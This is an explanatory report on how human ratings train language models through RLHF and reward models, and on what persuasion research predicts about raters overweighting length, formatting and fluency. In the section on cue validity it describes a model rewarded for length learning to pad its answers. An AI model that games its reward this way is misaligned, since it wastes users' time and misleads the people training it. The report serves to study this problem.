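# Superficial cues that human raters of AI answers reward, and what persuasion psychology predicts about them

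## How do human ratings shape a language model, and what makes a cue superficial?

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, which makes it good at continuing a document but unreliable as an assistant. Developers then reward the kinds of answer they want, in a phase called post-training. Some answers are easy to reward correctly, because a sum has a right result and a program either passes its tests or fails them. There is no comparable check for a clear explanation or a good poem, so developers ask people which of the model's answers they prefer and train it to produce more of that kind. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

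The raters may be paid contractors or users casting a vote. Training on their choices works to the extent that they choose the better answer. But checking an answer's facts takes effort, while its length, layout and tone are apparent at a glance, so raters may choose based on those features instead.

### Collecting the ratings

Raters usually see two answers to one prompt side by side and choose the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early interface from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A worker held a conversation with the model, chose between two possible replies and marked the strength of the preference on an eight-point scale. The scale had no midpoint, so the worker could not call a tie; five-point versions allow one. Developers generally reduce each judgment to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training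 on it, so slight and strong preferences are recorded the same way. The two answers, with one marked as preferred, are called a preference pair.

Raters can also score answers one at a time, typically from 1 to 5, and developers can then pair the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Users also give feedback through Arena, a public site for comparing models where visitors see two answers and vote for one or declare a tie, and through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that many chat products put under each reply. According to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Arena reached about $100 million in annualized revenue in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to companies.

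Paid ratings are expensive. Lambert describes a smaller contract at around $500,000, with data arriving weekly over about six weeks and the buyer discarding much of the early data. Raters follow written instructions. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, included pages of guidance on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

However good the instructions are, a preference pair records only which answer the rater preferred. The chosen answer may still be wrong, just less wrong than the other. The pair also doesn't record the reason for the choice. In a toy example from Lambert's lecture, an annotator prefers "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower" to plain "Paris". The longer answer has more facts and more words, and the record doesn't show which of these led the annotator to choose it.

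### From choices to a reward

A language model produces far more answers during training than raters could ever read, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model gives any answer a score, r, and developers fit the scores so that they predict raters' choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

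The function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and A has a 73% predicted chance of being picked. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 7.0 and 6.0 would also give 73%. During training, a program uses the preference pairs to adjust the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become more probable. If the rater in the example picked B, which had only a 27% predicted chance, the adjustment raises B's score relative to A's.

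Developers then train the language model itself. It writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes an open model from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports sampling 16 answers to each of 128 prompts at every step of one stage of reinforcement learning. A shortcut called direct preference optimization uses the same human choices but trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

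Training can amplify small preferences among raters. Suppose two versions of an answer have the same content, but one is twice as long, and raters pick the longer one 60 times in 100. The reward model fits those choices best by scoring the longer version ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points, higher. That lead would outweigh a shorter answer's greater accuracy if the accuracy were worth 0.3 points. Although raters chose the longer version only 60% of the time, training that pushes the score upward favors it every time, unless developers correct for it. Lambert lists what the single score has to compress: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used. The Bradley–Terry formula does not separate these factors.

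### How much still rests on human judgment

By 2026 human preference was one of several sources of reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes human preference from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace the human labels, and from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical result or runs code. More recently, developers have turned to rubrics, which break answer quality into explicit criteria. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare or grade answers in place of a person) can assess each criterion, and a program combines the marks into one reward (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026).

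*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check, while preference-based reward models apply broadly but can be opaque. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant training signals for work that no machine can check.

NVIDIA's published training recipes show how the sources mix. The main reinforcement learning stage in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used verifiable rewards across a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, code, search and chat. For its chat examples, though, NVIDIA sampled several answers from another model and had a reward model pick the best. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) still lists RLHF alongside verifiable rewards in the larger model's training.

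The reward models in these recipes often write out their reasoning before they score, so they are LLM judges trained on human ratings. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* learned from the human preference dataset HelpSteer3, a selection of Arena votes and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model of the same type that assesses the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. Its engineers also adjusted the rewards for length and added a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality, evidently because they did not trust the raw score to keep answers short.

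The companies with the strongest models disclose less. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection" and other tasks. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and adds that chats users rate with the thumbs buttons may be used for training. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* lists AI trainers, employees and users among the people whose feedback trains its models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions user interactions and data from vendors and experienced professionals, but gives no figure for preference data. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

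There is no public figure for how much of a model's training relies on human ratings. Software can check much of the mathematics and code, while human ratings matter most for open-ended answers, where raters also have the least to check against. Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not remove this problem if the judge learned from their ratings.

### What makes a cue superficial

A superficial cue is a feature of an answer that someone can change without changing what the answer says or whether it is correct. Examples include bullet points, bold type, and a technical word used where a plain one would mean the same. To test a cue's effect, researchers can rewrite an answer so that one such feature changes and the content stays the same, then show raters both versions, called a counterfactual pair. Any consistent preference between them must come from the feature.

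Other features are only partly superficial. Extra words may be padding or may add facts. A citation can lead to real support or merely look scholarly. A confident tone is partly content, since readers use it to judge how far to rely on the claim. A rewriter who changes one of these features has to take care not to change the answer's substance too.

### Cue validity and cue weight

Raters may be right to let a superficial cue sway them. Psychologists can judge whether they are by using the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed to study visual perception, drawing on an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. In this model, a person infers something they can't observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather, from cues they can observe, such as today's temperature. Cue validity is how well a cue tracks the truth in a given set of cases, and cue weight is how strongly the cue moves the person's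 judgment when the truth stays the same.

*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early application of the model to experts. In 1955 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. Hammond also measured how each factor related to the IQ scores and how each clinician used it. These measurements can show where errors come from, such as a clinician relying on a factor that reveals little about IQ or neglecting one that reveals a lot.

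Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the algebra. The judgment Ys and the truth Ye are each a weighted sum of the same cues X, plus an error ε:

Ys = Σ βs,j Xj + εs

Ye = Σ βe,j Xj + εe

Here βs,j is the weight that the judge gives to cue j, and βe,j the weight that the cue deserves. The correlation between judgment and truth, ra, then breaks into parts:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

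G measures how closely predictions from the judge's weights match predictions from the weights the cues deserve. Re is how predictable the truth is from the cues, and Rs is how consistently the judge applies their own weights. C measures what the judgment and the truth share beyond the weighted cues. If the cues are things like word count and number of headings, a rater's careful reading would show up in C, because checking a claim gives the rater information that those counts don't contain.

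Karelaia and Hogarth's earlier analysis pooled 259 task environments; the journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249. In the earlier analysis, mean accuracy was 0.55 and mean matching (G) was 0.81. Matching averaged 0.88 where judges had two or three cues to weigh and 0.71 where they had more, and an AI answer offers many more than three. After adjustment for differences between the tasks, experts applied their weights more consistently than novices, but their weights were no closer to what the cues deserved. Information about how the cues relate to the truth helped people learn, but finding out the right answer after each judgment had no detectable benefit. The studies date from 1954 to 2006 and none of them concerned AI answers, so the figures do not transfer directly. The results suggest that some of a rater's weights will be off, and that hiring experts may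 not fix this.

Length shows why both quantities matter. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A 50-word answer warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and advises asking a pharmacist. A 150-word answer gives the same warning and advice, adds that the combination can harm the kidneys, and names acetaminophen as a common alternative. The longer answer is better, so a rater who picks it for its length chooses correctly. But if the 150 words instead restated the question, gave the same warning three times and closed with good wishes, that rater would choose an answer that takes three times as long to read and contains no more useful information.

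In a hypothetical example, raters skim and add half a point on a ten-point scale for every extra 100 words. If 100 more words improve the answers in a set by a full point on average, these raters give length too little credit. If the extra words are all padding, length has no validity, and the whole half point is error. Rewarding length is a mistake only where its weight exceeds its validity, and validity can change even if the raters don't, including through training. Padding is easier to produce than facts, so a model rewarded for length may pad, and its later long answers would then deserve less credit than its earlier ones.

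Raters who read closely have less reason to use length. Someone who has checked every claim in both answers about ibuprofen already knows that one of them covers the kidneys, so giving it extra credit for length would count the same merit twice. A cue deserves weight only for the information it adds to what a rater has worked out from the content, and it adds less as the rater reads more carefully. Psychologists describe a similar contrast between two routes to persuasion, one through a message's arguments and one through its cues. For raters of AI answers, the question is which cues get more weight than they deserve, and under what conditions.

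## When do people judge a message by cues instead of its arguments?

People tend to judge a message by simple cues when they have little reason or ability to think about its content. This is the central claim of the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986) describes the mixed results behind the theory. In decades of experiments, nearly every feature that researchers studied had increased persuasion in some situations, reduced it in others and made no difference in the rest. Even an expert speaker, whom one would expect to be more convincing, sometimes made no difference or reduced persuasion.

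Petty and Cacioppo proposed two routes to persuasion. On the central route, a person examines the arguments in a message and accepts its conclusion if they seem good. On the peripheral route, a person accepts or rejects the conclusion because of a simple cue, such as the speaker's looks, without examining the content much. A cue that sways people on the peripheral route may have no effect on people on the central route, which would explain why experiments on the same feature kept giving different results.

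### The elaboration likelihood model

Elaboration means careful thinking about the arguments and facts in a message, and elaboration likelihood is how probable such thinking is in a given situation. Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want their opinions to be correct but differ in how much work they will do. Suppose the US Treasury Secretary calls for a tax reform. One listener might consult tax attorneys and rework their own taxes under the new rules. Another might back the reform because the Secretary seems credible, or oppose it because it raises taxes. Many levels of effort lie between these, so the two routes are the ends of a continuum. Relying on cues is often sensible because nobody has time to examine every message.

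How carefully a person thinks about a message's arguments depends on motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when the topic affects the person or when they feel responsible for the outcome. It is also higher in people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Ability depends on how much the person already knows, whether anything distracts them and how easy the message is to understand. Careful thinking requires both motivation and ability, so a patient who badly wants to choose the right treatment may still have to go by the doctor's reputation if the medical evidence is too technical to follow.

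Petty and Cacioppo set out the theory in seven postulates. The most important one for ratings is that cues gain influence relative to arguments as people become less motivated or able to examine the arguments, and lose relative influence as people examine them more closely. Because the change is relative, a cue can still influence a careful reader somewhat.

Another postulate is that the same feature can act as an argument, act as a cue, or change how much people think and in what direction. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, recall a shampoo advertisement in which the endorsers' looks swayed interested and uninterested readers equally. The researchers had expected looks to matter mainly to the uninterested, and concluded afterwards that the endorsers' hair may have served as evidence that the shampoo worked. In another of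 Petty and Cacioppo's experiments, rhetorical questions made people think more about a message that didn't concern them, but disrupted the thinking of people whom the message did concern.

This flexibility helps the theory fit many results but also makes it harder to test. If a supposed cue sways careful readers, a researcher can say it was really an argument. The shampoo explanation would be more convincing if the researchers had predicted it.

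People can think hard about a message and still judge it badly. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective thinking, in which people assess arguments on their merits, from biased thinking, in which existing attitudes guide their thoughts. For example, a reader who dislikes a conclusion may work hard to find faults in a sound argument for it.

The last postulate is that opinions people form by the central route should last longer, predict behavior better and hold up better against counterarguments. But a rater's choice between two AI answers is recorded immediately, and it stays on record even if the opinion behind it soon fades.

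### The heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory at about the same time. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) contrasts systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, with heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule learned from experience. One such rule is that experts' statements are usually true, and another is that people generally agree with people they like. Applying a rule takes less effort than checking the arguments but is less reliable, so the theory predicts that people will switch to systematic processing when being right matters more to them than saving effort.

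Systematic processing closely resembles the central route. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) point out in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* that heuristic processing is narrower than the peripheral route. The peripheral route also includes conditioning, such as coming to like a proposal after hearing it over a pleasant lunch, which need not involve applying any rule.

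Chaiken's theory also puts more emphasis on people using both kinds of processing at once. A reader can notice that an author is an expert and still check the arguments. The reader may reject the message despite the author's expertise if the arguments are clearly bad, but rely on that expertise if they are inconclusive. Chaiken suggests that even when a topic matters to people, they may rely heavily on cues if the message offers too little argument to support a judgment. If so, motivating people to read carefully helps less with such messages.

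In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, the communication researcher James Stiff proposed replacing the elaboration likelihood model with Daniel Kahneman's elastic capacity model, in which people have more attention available when a task demands more. If attention can expand this way, people can attend more to a message's arguments without attending less to its cues.

### Experiments with experts and celebrities

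The standard experiment varies how good the arguments are, how favorable a cue is and how much the topic matters to the audience. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recorded proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. They told half the students that the university was considering changes for the following year, and the other half that the changes were ten years away. They attributed the proposal to either a local high school class or the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor.

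The recording contained eight arguments, either all strong or all weak. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The students then rated the proposal.

In the razor experiment, Petty and colleagues used the same design with a magazine advertisement. The 160 students looked through a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for a fictitious disposable razor called Edge. Half the students expected to choose a razor as a gift afterwards and read that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The others expected to choose a toothpaste. The endorsers were either two famous athletes or ordinary people from Bakersfield, California. The strong version included the claim that Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest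 competitor, and the weak version included the claim that it floats in water.

The table shows how much each change improved the average rating. The exam ratings are standardized and the razor ratings use a scale from −4 to 4, so rows can be compared within each experiment but not between the two experiments.

| Experiment | Does the topic affect the audience? | Gain from strong instead of weak arguments | Gain from expert or celebrity |
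|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Yes | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Exam | No | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Razor | Yes | 3.1 | −0.2 |
| Razor | No | 0.9 | 1.1 |

In both experiments, arguments mattered more to the students whom the topic affected, and the cue mattered more to the others. But even the students who expected a toothpaste preferred the razor with better arguments, by a statistically significant margin. This result fits a continuum better than a switch between two modes.

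In the exam experiment, students whom the proposal would affect remembered no more of the arguments than the rest did, and students who remembered more were no more likely to agree. Agreement therefore seems to have depended on how students evaluated the arguments. In the razor experiment, better arguments improved both students' opinions of Edge and their stated intention to buy it. The celebrities improved students' opinions but had no significant effect on their intention to buy.

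Besides personal relevance, Petty and colleagues list the number of people responsible for evaluating a message as an influence on effort. They cite a 1980 study by Petty, Harkins and Williams, which found that people put less effort into an evaluation when they shared responsibility for it.

### When does a longer message persuade?

The number of arguments in a message is harder to classify than a celebrity's photograph, because readers who skim can treat a large number as a cue, while readers who study the arguments have more evidence to consider. Two early lines of research seemed to conflict over which readers it influences.

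Chaiken gave 183 students at the University of Massachusetts an interview with a university administrator who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to trimesters. The administrator gave either two or six arguments, and seemed likable or unlikable because he had just praised or insulted undergraduates. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, so their opinion of it had consequences, while the others expected to discuss a different topic.

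Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions significantly more after reading six arguments than after reading two, and the administrator's likability made no difference to them. The other students responded to likability, but the number of arguments had no significant effect on them. The number of arguments therefore seemed to matter only to the careful readers, whereas one would expect a cue to matter mainly to the others.

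Petty and colleagues objected that this doesn't show careful reading, because students could have favored the side with more arguments without thinking about any of them. In their own exam experiment, they therefore always used eight arguments and varied only the quality, which listeners can't judge by counting.

In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo had students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for a comprehensive exam that would begin either the next year or in ten years. *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) reports that students whom the exam would not affect agreed more after nine weak arguments than after three strong ones, while students whom it would affect agreed more after the three strong ones. A Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality and the number of arguments"), adds that among the students whom the exam would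 affect, extra arguments increased persuasion when they were strong and reduced it when they were weak.

This suggests that Chaiken's longer messages may have persuaded the careful readers because the additional arguments were reasonably good, which would reconcile the studies. The students who expected to discuss the topic spent longer reading and remembered more of the arguments, which is hard to explain if they were only counting them. Readers like these treated the extra arguments as further evidence, while the students in Petty and Cacioppo's study whom the issue did not affect personally used the number of arguments as a cue.

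The conflict is also smaller than the significance tests suggest. Across the likable and unlikable versions, moving from two arguments to six changed opinions by an average of about 1.7 points on a 15-point scale among Chaiken's careful readers and about 0.8 points among the others. The second estimate is too uncertain to establish an effect, but it doesn't rule one out. The two groups did not differ significantly in their response to the number of arguments (p = 0.24) or to likability (p = 0.25).

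Chaiken's second experiment supported the general theory more clearly. Eighty students at the University of Toronto read either five arguments from an unlikable speaker or one from a likable speaker. Those who believed the proposal could take effect soon changed their opinions slightly more after the five arguments (3.7 points against 2.8), but the difference was not significant. Those who believed it was years away changed theirs significantly more for the likable speaker (4.7 points against 2.2).

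Neither of these designs isolates length, because a message with more arguments contains more to agree with. Wood and colleagues came closer to isolating it. They asked 120 students in Milwaukee to list facts they knew about preserving the environment and times they had acted on the issue, then divided the students into three groups by how much they listed. One or two weeks later, the students read three arguments against preservation, either strong or weak. The long versions of the arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 75. The long versions were more detailed but conveyed essentially the same information, and students in a pretest judged them to be about as strong as the short ones.

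Wood and colleagues expected less knowledgeable students to follow a rule that "length implies strength". They reasoned that people could learn this rule if compelling messages tend to be longer. On a 15-point scale, the students who had listed least ended up about 1.5 points closer to the writer's position after a long message than after a short one. Argument quality had no significant effect on their opinions. Among the students who had listed most, length made a difference of only 0.1 points, while strong arguments moved opinions about 1.1 points further than weak ones.

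As in Chaiken's first experiment, the comparisons within groups are more convincing than the comparison between them. The test of whether length affected the three groups differently was not significant (p < 0.17). The researchers also measured knowledge instead of assigning it at random, and students who knew more tended to care more about the issue, so ability and motivation are hard to separate.

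Students in all three groups, including the knowledgeable ones, rated the writer of a long message as more expert than the writer of a short one. Wood and colleagues took this as a sign that the two kinds of processing run in parallel. The knowledgeable students seem to have formed the same impression from length as everyone else, but had better information to base their opinion on.

Not every study finds that the number of arguments matters. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) compared nine arguments with three, and gave some students a stake in the issue by letting them vote on their final exam questions. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, and the study found no significant main effects.

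Adding points can backfire even when they are true and relevant. Weaver and colleagues showed 34 smokers either the US National Institutes of Health's list of ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest reasons from it. On a seven-point scale, the smokers' average inclination to quit was 5.4 after two reasons and 3.9 after ten. The researchers suggest that readers average the strength of the reasons instead of adding it up, so a weak reason, such as better-smelling clothes, makes a list that includes lung cancer less persuasive. Yet when they asked other people which list would work better in a campaign, 88% chose the longer one.

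In another of their studies, students who scored high on need for cognition reported stronger intentions to exercise after reading three reasons than after reading ten. Students who scored low showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, but it wasn't significant. The study had 54 participants and a borderline result (p = 0.05), so it is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the 1984 finding that careful readers penalize a message for its weaker points.

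### How well do the findings replicate?

Most of these experiments had about 20 people in each condition, which is few for testing an interaction, such as whether argument quality matters more to one group than to another. Small samples often miss real interactions, and the ones they detect tend to look larger than they are.

The largest test, by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris in 1983, concerned need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking. Students from the top and bottom thirds of a need-for-cognition scale read strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam. Both groups rated the strong arguments higher, but the gap was wider among the high scorers. This interaction accounted for 17% of the variation that the study's other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.17).

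*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton et al., 2016) repeated the test with 2,365 participants at 20 sites in the United States and Canada. Participants again rated strong arguments higher than weak ones, but the effect was far smaller than in the original (partial eta squared of 0.03 instead of 0.59). The interaction was close to zero (p = 0.72), and the upper limit of its confidence interval was 0.002. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, classes the outcome as mixed.

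Ebersole and colleagues considered several explanations for not finding the interaction. They had measured need for cognition with six questions instead of the original 34, which made the scale less reliable, but they doubted that this alone could hide the effect in so large a sample. Comparing only the top and bottom thirds of scorers, as the 1983 study did, didn't produce the interaction either. The interaction also didn't tend to be larger at sites where argument quality had more effect.

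Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016, suggesting possible limitations of the replication, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of these in 2017. Their revised procedure produced the predicted interaction, but the Many Labs 3 procedure did not.

In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) repeated that comparison with 1,219 people in nine locations. With the revised procedure, they also found the interaction, but it was much smaller than in Luttrell, Petty and Xu's study. Its f², the variation an effect explains divided by the variation left unexplained, was 0.025. The 1983 result converts to about 0.20 on the same measure, but that study compared only people at the extremes of a scale, which tends to enlarge an effect.

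Ebersole and colleagues did not replicate the other part of the finding, that the revised procedure works better than the Many Labs 3 one (p = 0.135), so it is still unclear why the first large replication found no effect. They still recommend the revised procedure, with large samples.

People who enjoy thinking probably do respond somewhat more to the quality of arguments, but the difference seems small and hard to detect. The replications tested this personality trait, whereas the exam and razor experiments assigned personal relevance at random, so the failure in Many Labs 3 doesn't directly count against those experiments. But the evidence on relevance is also mixed. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation from Purdue University, describes the earlier studies of personal consequences as "somewhat unstable" and reports some support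 for the theory from two further experiments. The classic experiments are therefore a poor guide to how large the effect will be elsewhere, even where they have the direction right.

### Objections to the theory

One objection to Petty and Cacioppo's theory is that they define strong arguments by their effects. They test arguments on a group and call a message strong if people who think about it have mostly favorable thoughts, and weak if they have mostly unfavorable ones. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) relays a criticism from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. If strong arguments persuaded careful readers no better than weak ones, researchers would not take this as evidence against the theory, because they could conclude that the arguments had not really differed in strength.

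The criticism is right about careful readers, because their preference for strong arguments follows almost from the definition of a strong argument. The criticism is weaker for the claim that argument quality matters less to people who think less, since the definition doesn't guarantee this. Many Labs 3 shows that the prediction can fail.

An argument can be "strong" in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, meaning that it produces favorable thoughts, because it is well supported or because it promises something attractive. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports experimental evidence that the classic materials mix the two. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken separated them by varying both how desirable a policy's effects would be and how well the arguments supported the claim that those effects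 would occur. Only the support bears on whether an argument is correct, so evidence that careful readers prefer strong arguments does not show that they can recognize true ones.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) raised the more basic objection that persuasion has one route rather than two. In their unimodel, cues and arguments are the same kind of evidence. One student might reason that experts are usually right and that an expert commission supports the exam, so the exam is probably a good idea. Another might reason that universities should do what raises test scores and that the exam raises them. Both students combine a piece of information with a belief about what it implies.

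The classic experiments cannot easily rule this out, because their cues were also quicker to take in than their arguments. Students in the exam experiment could learn who had written the report from a short description, but they had to follow eight arguments to judge its case. Those with little at stake may have used whatever took the least effort. In the environment experiment, the arguments themselves contained cues. The strong ones cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while a weak one relied on the opinion of a friend's father. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that students could have used these surface signs to tell strong arguments from weak ones without examining the reasoning.

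Defenders of the two-route theory can reply that it doesn't sort information into cues and arguments by type. Petty and Cacioppo's postulates allow the same fact about a speaker to be a cue for one person and an argument for another, depending on how each uses it. Defenders can also point to conditioning. A pleasant lunch may improve someone's opinion of a proposal, but it is hard to count the lunch as evidence because it gives no reason to believe anything about the proposal.

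Both accounts predict that people in a hurry will rely on whatever is quickest to take in, but they suggest different remedies. If effort is what matters, a short, simple argument should sway a hurried reader as readily as a cue does, and making the relevant facts quicker to check could help even if readers are no more motivated.

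## Why does text that is easy to read or already familiar seem truer?

The cues in the classic persuasion experiments were facts about a message, such as who wrote it or how many arguments it contained. The ease of reading a message can also sway people, though few readers would think of it as a fact about the message. Psychologists call the felt ease of reading or understanding something processing fluency. They theorize that people find a statement more believable when it takes less effort to read, and that encountering a statement once makes it easier to take in the next time.

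### How ease turns into belief

Some features of a text, such as dark print or a familiar topic, make it easier to process. Readers notice the ease but usually not its cause, and they treat the ease as information about whatever they are judging. Suppose a student who doesn't know where Osorno is has to judge the sentence "Osorno is in Chile". If it appears in blue letters on a white screen, the student reads it easily, feels that it sounds right and answers "true". In pale yellow letters, the same sentence takes more effort to read and seems more doubtful.

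Schwarz (2020) distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of seeing or hearing something, from the ease of working out what it means. Fluency can also influence judgments other than truth. In three experiments reported in *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* (Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz, 1998), people found pictures prettier when the contrast with the background was higher, and liked them more when they saw them for longer. A rater who has to say which of two answers is better could therefore favor the easier one because it seems more accurate or because they like it more.

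What people infer from ease depends partly on what they have learned. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people learned to associate ease with falsehood and then judged easier statements less true. One of the paper's reviewers notes in the published *Peer Review File* that ease is often a valid sign of truth, because statements are easier to process when they are coherent, fit what people know or have wide agreement. In the reviewer's view, people go wrong because they are insensitive to the source of the ease, so they mistake the effect of a readable font for a sign of coherence.

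### Contrast, rhyme and wording

The Osorno example comes from *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), in which Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements that placed a city in a country. Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in blue or red, which were highly visible against the white background, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were only moderately visible. Students judged the highly visible statements true more often than chance, and the others at chance level. The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

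The effect may be smaller still. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that tested a later version of the idea, in which readers respond mainly to an unexpected switch from hard-to-read text to easy text. Participants read high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make processing easier, but neither the contrast nor the switch affected how true they judged the statements to be. After combining these results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

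In 2000 Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh showed people unfamiliar sayings. On average, people rated rhyming sayings, such as "woes unite foes", as more accurate descriptions of human behavior than non-rhyming versions with the same meaning, such as "woes unite enemies". In 2006 Daniel Oppenheimer replaced simple words in essays with longer synonyms, and readers judged the writers to be less intelligent. Readers also thought less of writers whose text appeared in a hard-to-read font. But when the text was hard to read for an obvious and irrelevant reason, readers overcorrected and rated the writer more highly. This fits the theory, since a reader who knows why a page is hard to read has no reason to blame the writer.

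Studies that reword a text are harder to interpret than studies that change its color, because rewording changes more than how easy the text is to read. A rhyme can make a saying sound like an established proverb, which would be a reason to trust it. A long synonym may be slightly wrong in context, and readers could reasonably think less of the writer for it.

A direct test did not support another wording effect from earlier research, in which people believed statements more when the language was concrete instead of abstract. *Dispelling illusions of truth* (Henderson, 2021) reports two preregistered experiments, designed with help from one of the original researchers, that found no effect large enough to meet the study's minimum for a meaningful one. Henderson takes this as a reason to be skeptical of other effects that depend on subtle changes to a text. Andrew Meyer and colleagues also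 found no benefit when they pooled 17 experiments in 2015 on a related claim, that hard-to-read fonts make people reason more carefully.

The evidence that repetition makes text seem truer is much stronger, but it does not prove that ease of understanding matters more than ease of seeing. As the reviewer in the *Peer Review File* points out, that comparison would require a change in contrast and a repetition that made reading feel easier by the same amount.

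### The illusory truth effect

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a statement truer if one has encountered it before. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977. Their participants judged the validity of true statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and false ones, such as "The People's Republic of China was founded in 1947". According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, participants returned two and four weeks later to judge a mixture of old and new statements. They rated the old ones as more valid, whether true or false.

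In most later experiments, participants read some statements or rate how interesting they are, then judge the truth of those statements along with new ones. The effect does not require exact repetition. In *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques cite an experiment in which people were more willing to believe that the Statue of Liberty's extended right arm is 42 feet long if they had earlier seen just the words "Statue of Liberty".

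Fluency is the leading explanation, but another is the referential theory, in which a statement activates related ideas in memory and repetition strengthens the links between them. People then judge the statement true because it connects many ideas that fit together. If this theory is right, repeating a statement that clashes with what someone already knows should do little to make it seem truer.

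Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants, and estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings on a six-point scale had a standard deviation of about one point, repetition would add a little over a third of a point. The main earlier estimate came from a 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies by Alice Dechêne and colleagues. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) reports that the 2010 meta-analysis found an effect of 0.39 when comparing ratings of the same statements before and after repetition, and 0.50 when comparing repeated statements with new ones.

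The 2026 figure includes a correction for small studies, which tended to report larger effects. Such a pattern can arise when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The correction fits a line to the results:

gi = b0 + b1 × SEi²

Here gi is the effect in study i and SEi is its standard error, which is larger for less precise studies. The corrected estimate is b0, the effect the line predicts for a study with no sampling error.

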